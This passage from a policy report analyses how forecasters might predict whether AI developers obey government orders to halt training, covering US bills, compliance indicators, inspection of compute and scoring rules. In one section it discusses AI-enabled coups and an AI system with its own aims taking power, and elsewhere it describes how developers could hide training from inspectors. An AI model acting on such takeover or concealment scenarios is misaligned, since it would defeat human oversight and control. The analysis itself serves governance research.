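Forecasters know least about the last question, which is also the closest to the conditional probability of compliance. They could start to build a record by publishing, before every contested decision, the chance that the actor loses and the chance that it complies if it loses. Bright Line Watch already asks experts for such pairs. Most of the compliance forecasts will never resolve, but across enough elections, lawsuits and regulatory cases some will, and researchers could then fit a correction to them, as Little did for ordinary forecasts.

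## Adapting the indicators to AI developers and AI-empowered actors

Forecasters can't get a base rate from AI developers' own record, so they have to borrow indicators from elections, courts and other companies, and judge how well each one applies to AI developers. That depends partly on what a developer is ordered to do. A developer that readily obeys an order to publish a safety report might still refuse an order to stop its largest training run.

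### Orders that US authorities could issue

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing and would let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

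Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Its sponsors also want emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, Rep. Sara Jacobs' office wrote in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That authority would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

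The July text of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which she has since revised, sets out in detail how an emergency order could work:

1. **Provisional order.** The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgement that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first.
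2. **Hearing.** The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide.
3. **Final order.** This would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.
4. **Court review.** The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but suing would not suspend the order.

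Each order would have to include a timeline for compliance, which forecasters could use as a deadline. It would also cover modified versions of the banned model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade it by continuing the work under another name. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days could cost $900 million. That won't deter a developer that expects to gain more by finishing the run. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could also go to prison for up to ten years.

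Other proposals would give the power to different people. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, and would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, also on Lieu's website, lists possible triggers. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let a judge in Washington halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

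| Proposal | Who decides | Possible order | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Refuse approval for a release | Before any advanced model comes out |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary and the department's AI testing centre | Block a release, halt a model or limit growth in capabilities | The model fails safety standards or poses a serious and immediate danger |
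| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Slow, suspend or shut down a model | For example, it evades shutdown, or causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge in Washington | Prohibit release or use | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The thresholds also affect how much forecasters can learn. With a high threshold, officials would issue few orders, and only in extreme circumstances, so forecasters would learn little about how developers respond to ordinary orders.

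### Which indicators carry over

The last column of this table is a judgement, since nobody has measured any of these effects among AI developers.

| Indicator | Evidence so far | Counterpart at an AI developer | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past compliance | A previous handover is the strongest indicator in Bas and Stone's model; Apple's Dutch commission foreshadowed its American one | Has it obeyed earlier orders in full and on time? | Well for similar orders, poorly if far more is at stake |
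| Chances of winning later | Mostly theory, with conflicting evidence from elections | Could it catch up after a halt? Will it need the regulator's approval again? | Partly, because a lost lead may be permanent |
| Personal cost of losing | Weak evidence that leaders stay on because they fear prosecution | Would obeying cost executives their posts or fortunes? Would disobeying expose them to prison? | Moderately |
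| Protection by a government | US support for X in Europe; weak evidence on leaders close to Washington | Does a government rely on its models or defend it abroad? | Well for foreign orders, poorly for orders from the protecting government |
| Clarity of the order | Apple exploited an order that did not mention price, but US officials have disobeyed clear ones | Does the order name the run, the deadline and any successor models? | Well, if inspectors can check the result |
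| Ease of detecting a violation | Theory, and the contrast between Apple's visible links and its hidden motives | Can outsiders tell what the chips are doing? | Well, and it probably matters more here |
| Power to change the rules | Uber and Lyft won a ballot measure; European governments narrowed a pensions ruling | Can it get a new law passed or change its own charter? | Well, though using this power need not involve disobedience |
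| Dependence on people who could refuse | Theory about officials; OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board vote | Which engineers, suppliers and managers would it need to defy the order? | Uncertain, because AI may replace them and they may side with the developer |

Government protection needs the most care as an indicator, because the same relationship can make a developer obey one authority and resist another. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Outsiders know little about the details of that approach. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A developer that needs federal officials' goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to obey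 them. If those officials also value its models, the developer may be readier to resist a European regulator or a state court, because it can expect their help.

Developers are also trying to shape the rules that will bind them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises Anthropic's draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and says the draft arguably makes keeping a dangerous model off the market harder than it is today. Lobbying for a narrower law is legal, and a company can sincerely think broad powers unwise. The draft is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would obey an order it opposed, but better evidence that the company would try to narrow the government's power before an order came.

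A change in the law can also end a dispute before anyone sees whether the loser would have complied. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed something similar, a state could lose its power to enforce an order without the developer having disobeyed it. None of the three main proposals overrides stronger state laws.

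Staff opinion is easy to misread too. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the signatories include chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. Signing a request that company leaders have also signed takes much less courage than refusing to work on a banned training run. A forecaster would learn more from how the company has treated employees who objected to its decisions, and from whether a few engineers could continue the work without them.

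### What AI may change

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a restraint on even the most powerful rulers. Dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did this work, a small group might take or keep power without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategic planning and cyber offence. They think that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

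In the compliance inequality, replacing people with AI raises q, the chance that a refusal succeeds. Suppose a president who has lost an election can stay only if 20 officials all cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of cooperating. All 20 will cooperate 12% of the time. If AI does the work of 17 of them, the other three will all cooperate 73% of the time.

AI could also lower c, the cost of the conflict. A strike by civil servants does less damage if AI keeps tax collection and payments running, and losing engineers hurts a company less if AI writes its code.

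The next table uses the earlier formula, with one term in office worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The cost of conflict is already subtracted from the value of refusing.

| Case | p | q | c | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Loser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | Complies |
| Refusal is likelier to succeed | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 | Complies |
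| Conflict costs less | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.90 | Complies |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.15 | Refuses |
| The winner gains a lasting lead | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.50 | Refuses |

Small changes in q and c can together lead a loser to refuse the outcome, even if neither change would alone. A forecaster who checks q and c separately could miss this.

The last row shows a different problem. Przeworski's losers wait because they expect a real chance of winning later rounds. If a lead in AI development can become permanent, losing one round may mean losing all later ones too, and p falls. The winner also has less reason to allow another round.

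For a developer, p depends on whether the order also binds its rivals. If only one company has to stop for 90 days, the others may overtake it, but if all of them stop, its position hardly changes and it has more reason to obey. The developer's beliefs matter more here than the truth, because it may refuse in order to protect a lead that would not have lasted anyway. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that short interruptions have not been decisive so far.

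AI may free powerful actors less than this argument implies. A developer that needs fewer people still depends on others for chips, electricity, money and customers. The July FRONTIER text would bind anyone who knowingly acts together with a developer to break an order, so a cloud company that kept supplying computing power for a banned run could face penalties itself.

This dependence is more useful when a cutoff takes effect quickly. Chips already in a data centre keep running if the manufacturer stops deliveries, so an embargo would do little during a 90-day order. Cutting off electricity works at once, but it would also shut down services that hospitals or businesses use, so officials may hesitate. Suppliers may also side with the developer, as Microsoft sided with Altman in 2023. A government is harder to cut off than a company, because it may control the electricity supply itself.

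AI systems might also decline to carry out unlawful orders. In the example of the president, suppose one model has replaced the 17 officials and has a 50% chance of declining. The chance that she gets all the cooperation she needs falls from 73% to 36%. But if she can have the model retrained or replaced, she can raise that figure again, which is harder to do with 17 officials. A model may also have trouble identifying what is unlawful, especially if the government's lawyers have supplied an argument that the order the government is breaking doesn't apply.

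Relying on AI to seize power is risky for the person who does it. A reply to Davidson and colleagues on the forum LessWrong argues that such a person has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it under control. An AI system with aims of its own could then take power for itself. This risk might lead a cautious ruler to keep more people involved than she needs, some of whom could still refuse to cooperate, but it would not deter a reckless one.

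For an AI-empowered actor, asking who could still stop a refusal to honour the outcome is therefore more useful than counting staff. A forecaster can check whether someone outside the leader's circle has to approve important actions, who can change the AI systems' instructions, and whether anyone independent would notice such a change.

### Checking whether training has stopped

It is harder to see whether an AI developer has stopped training a model than whether a president has left office. An outgoing president leaves in public on a known date, and the next day everyone can see whose orders officials follow. Training takes place on chips inside data centres and can stop without any change visible from the street. A developer can also use the same chips to train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon.

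Inspectors could make a violation obvious by switching off every chip, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this could be very disruptive, since AI may be supporting critical services. It therefore describes ways to rule out large training runs while letting permitted work continue. One is to exempt data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for such a run, which inspectors can confirm by visiting. This becomes less reliable as developers get better at distributed training, which uses many small sites to train one model.

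A developer might also train models at a site the inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests ways to find hidden sites, including satellite images, records from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspect buildings. At known sites, cameras could help show whether anyone has moved chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. Inspectors could also look for hidden rooms during construction.

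Both papers are about agreements between countries, where inspectors usually need the host government's consent. A court dealing with a company in its own country has an easier task, since it can demand internal records and question engineers under oath. Apple's plan came to light that way through its documents, but only after a year of litigation, much longer than a 90-day halt would last.

The July FRONTIER text would add some routine reporting. The largest developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and send the government a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All covered developers would have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. These reports would help officials decide whether to issue an order, but they are too infrequent or too dependent on the developer's honesty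 to show whether the developer is obeying the order.

Frequent inspections would work better. If an inspector had a 30% chance of noticing a banned run on each visit, three independent monthly visits during a 90-day order would have a 66% chance of catching it. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could see much more than a monthly visitor, if they had access to records of computing use as well as finished models.

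An order to halt a main training run should state whether the developer must also stop preparing the run's data, testing ideas on smaller models, or improving the last saved version. Otherwise, even under perfect monitoring, the developer can carry on with much of the work and argue in good faith that it has complied.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a federal court orders a leading American AI developer to halt a training run within 48 hours and keep it halted for 90 days, and no higher court suspends the order. A forecaster wants to estimate the probability that the developer stops in substance and on time.

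No source has data on how often companies obey orders like this, so she must choose between imperfect reference classes. One is lawsuits in which American courts blocked the Trump administration's actions. Judges found violations in about 12% of them, which implies 88% compliance, though the true rate was probably lower. These cases involve a powerful party with good lawyers facing a domestic court. The other class is national leaders whom voters rejected. In Bas and Stone's average case, 69% of them step down. Like the developer, these leaders might be giving up the source of their power, but some of them command armies, which the developer does not.

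She then adjusts for three indicators. The simplest way is to use odds, the chance of compliance divided by the chance of noncompliance. An 88% chance is odds of 7.3, and a 69% chance is odds of 2.2. She multiplies the odds by a number above 1 for each indicator that favours compliance and by a number below 1 for each that counts against it. These multipliers are invented to show the method.

| Step | Weight | Starting from lawsuits | Starting from rejected leaders |
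|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 88% | 69% |
| The developer promptly obeyed an earlier, smaller order | × 1.5 | 92% | 77% |
| Its rivals can keep training | × 0.4 | 81% | 57% |
| Outsiders can't easily check | × 0.5 | 69% | 40% |

The forecast for the same developer is 69% with one class and 40% with the other. Changing a single weight usually changes the forecast less. With a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5 for the difficulty of checking, the two forecasts rise to 78% and 52%.

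Part of the gap may come from double-counting. A rejected leader can also fall permanently behind her rivals, so the 69% base rate already includes some of that effect. If it includes all of it, the forecaster should leave out the 0.4 weight, and the second forecast becomes 63%. Before making any adjustments, the forecaster should therefore ask why she chose a class and leave out any indicator that led her to choose it.

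The terms of the order could help her choose. A fixed 90-day halt with a good prospect of resuming would be more like the lawsuits, most of which concerned particular policies. An order that the authorities could renew indefinitely while rivals kept working would be more like losing office.

The chance that a court finds a violation is lower than the chance that one occurs. If the developer has a 69% chance of complying and the court would discover half of all violations, the chance of a finding is only about 16%. A forecaster who scored every case without a finding as compliance would then record a compliance rate of about 84%. Poor monitoring can therefore raise the recorded rate even though it makes real compliance less likely.

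### Three questions that forecasters could score

Forecasters should fix the definition of compliance before an order exists, when neither side knows which definition will help it. These examples each name a deadline, an arbiter and a rule for partial compliance:

| If this happens | Will this follow? | Who decides | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, the Florida court orders OpenAI to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT | OpenAI obeys for the first 90 days the order is in force | The judge in the case; Yes if she has found no violation by 31 December 2027 | An age check that misses some minors counts as Yes unless the judge finds it inadequate |
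| By 31 December 2028, a US court or official orders a developer to halt a training run | The run has stopped by the order's own deadline | Three outside engineers, named when the question opens, using inspection reports and court records | No if the work continues at another site or on a model derived from the banned one |
| By 31 December 2027, a federal court orders a US agency to stop using an AI system | The agency has stopped within 30 days | The judge who issued the order, in a ruling by 31 March 2028 | No if any office the order covers still uses the system, or a renamed copy of it |

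Forecasters should cancel a question if nobody issues the order, if a court suspends it before the compliance period ends, or if the arbiter lacks the evidence to decide. In the Florida question, however, a lack of complaints counts as Yes, because somebody who saw minors using ChatGPT could easily complain to the judge. That rule would work poorly for a training run, where a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody could check for violations.

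Asking the training question for both the order's deadline and 30 days later would distinguish a developer that stops a week late (No, then Yes) from one that never stops (No both times). Forecasters should also give the probability that anyone issues each order. They have usually been too pessimistic about events of this kind, but nobody has the scored conditional forecasts needed to correct for that bias here.

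### Smaller orders as earlier tests

Authorities will issue many minor orders to AI developers before they try to stop a major training run. Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer would face a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register, up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules on reports and audits, and up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. Forecasters could record how each developer responds to the registration, reporting and audit rules, and use that record to predict how it would respond to an emergency order.

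Some of these tests don't need a new law. The FTC has already demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Missing that deadline would count as disobeying a formal outcome only if the demand is legally binding, but a developer's response would be informative either way.

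Failing to meet a minor order is more revealing than meeting one. Suppose a forecaster gives a developer a 70% chance of obeying a major order. She thinks a developer that would obey it also meets each minor order 95% of the time, while one that would refuse still meets each minor order 80% of the time, because complying requires so little sacrifice. If the developer meets five minor orders in a row, her estimate rises from 70% to 85%. If it fails to meet the first one, her estimate falls to 37%. The five successes should raise her estimate by less if the same compliance department handled them all in one week, since they are not really independent.

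Small tests of whether a developer will obey a major order work best when they resemble that order. For example, a regulator could order the developer to pause a training run for a few hours while inspectors watch. This would mainly test whether the developer can stop the run and whether the inspectors can tell that it has stopped, but an unexplained delay or an argument about access would also be a warning that the developer might resist a major order.

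Regulators can distort this record by avoiding orders they expect a developer to defy. This makes the recorded compliance rate too high and leaves out the cases most like a major halt. An agency that trusts its own record may then issue a difficult order without preparing to enforce it.

Publication rules can bias the record the other way. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary would have to publish final orders and any decision to rescind an order, but not a provisional order that lapsed. The public would therefore hear of every dispute that led to a final order, but might never hear of a developer that obeyed a provisional order until it lapsed. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, so its committees could calculate a less biased compliance rate than outside forecasters.

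Agencies could reduce both biases by recording every order they seriously considered and why they dropped any they did not issue, then publishing the record after a few years. They could also choose some developers at random for inspections and short test pauses, so that selection isn't limited to companies officials are willing to confront.
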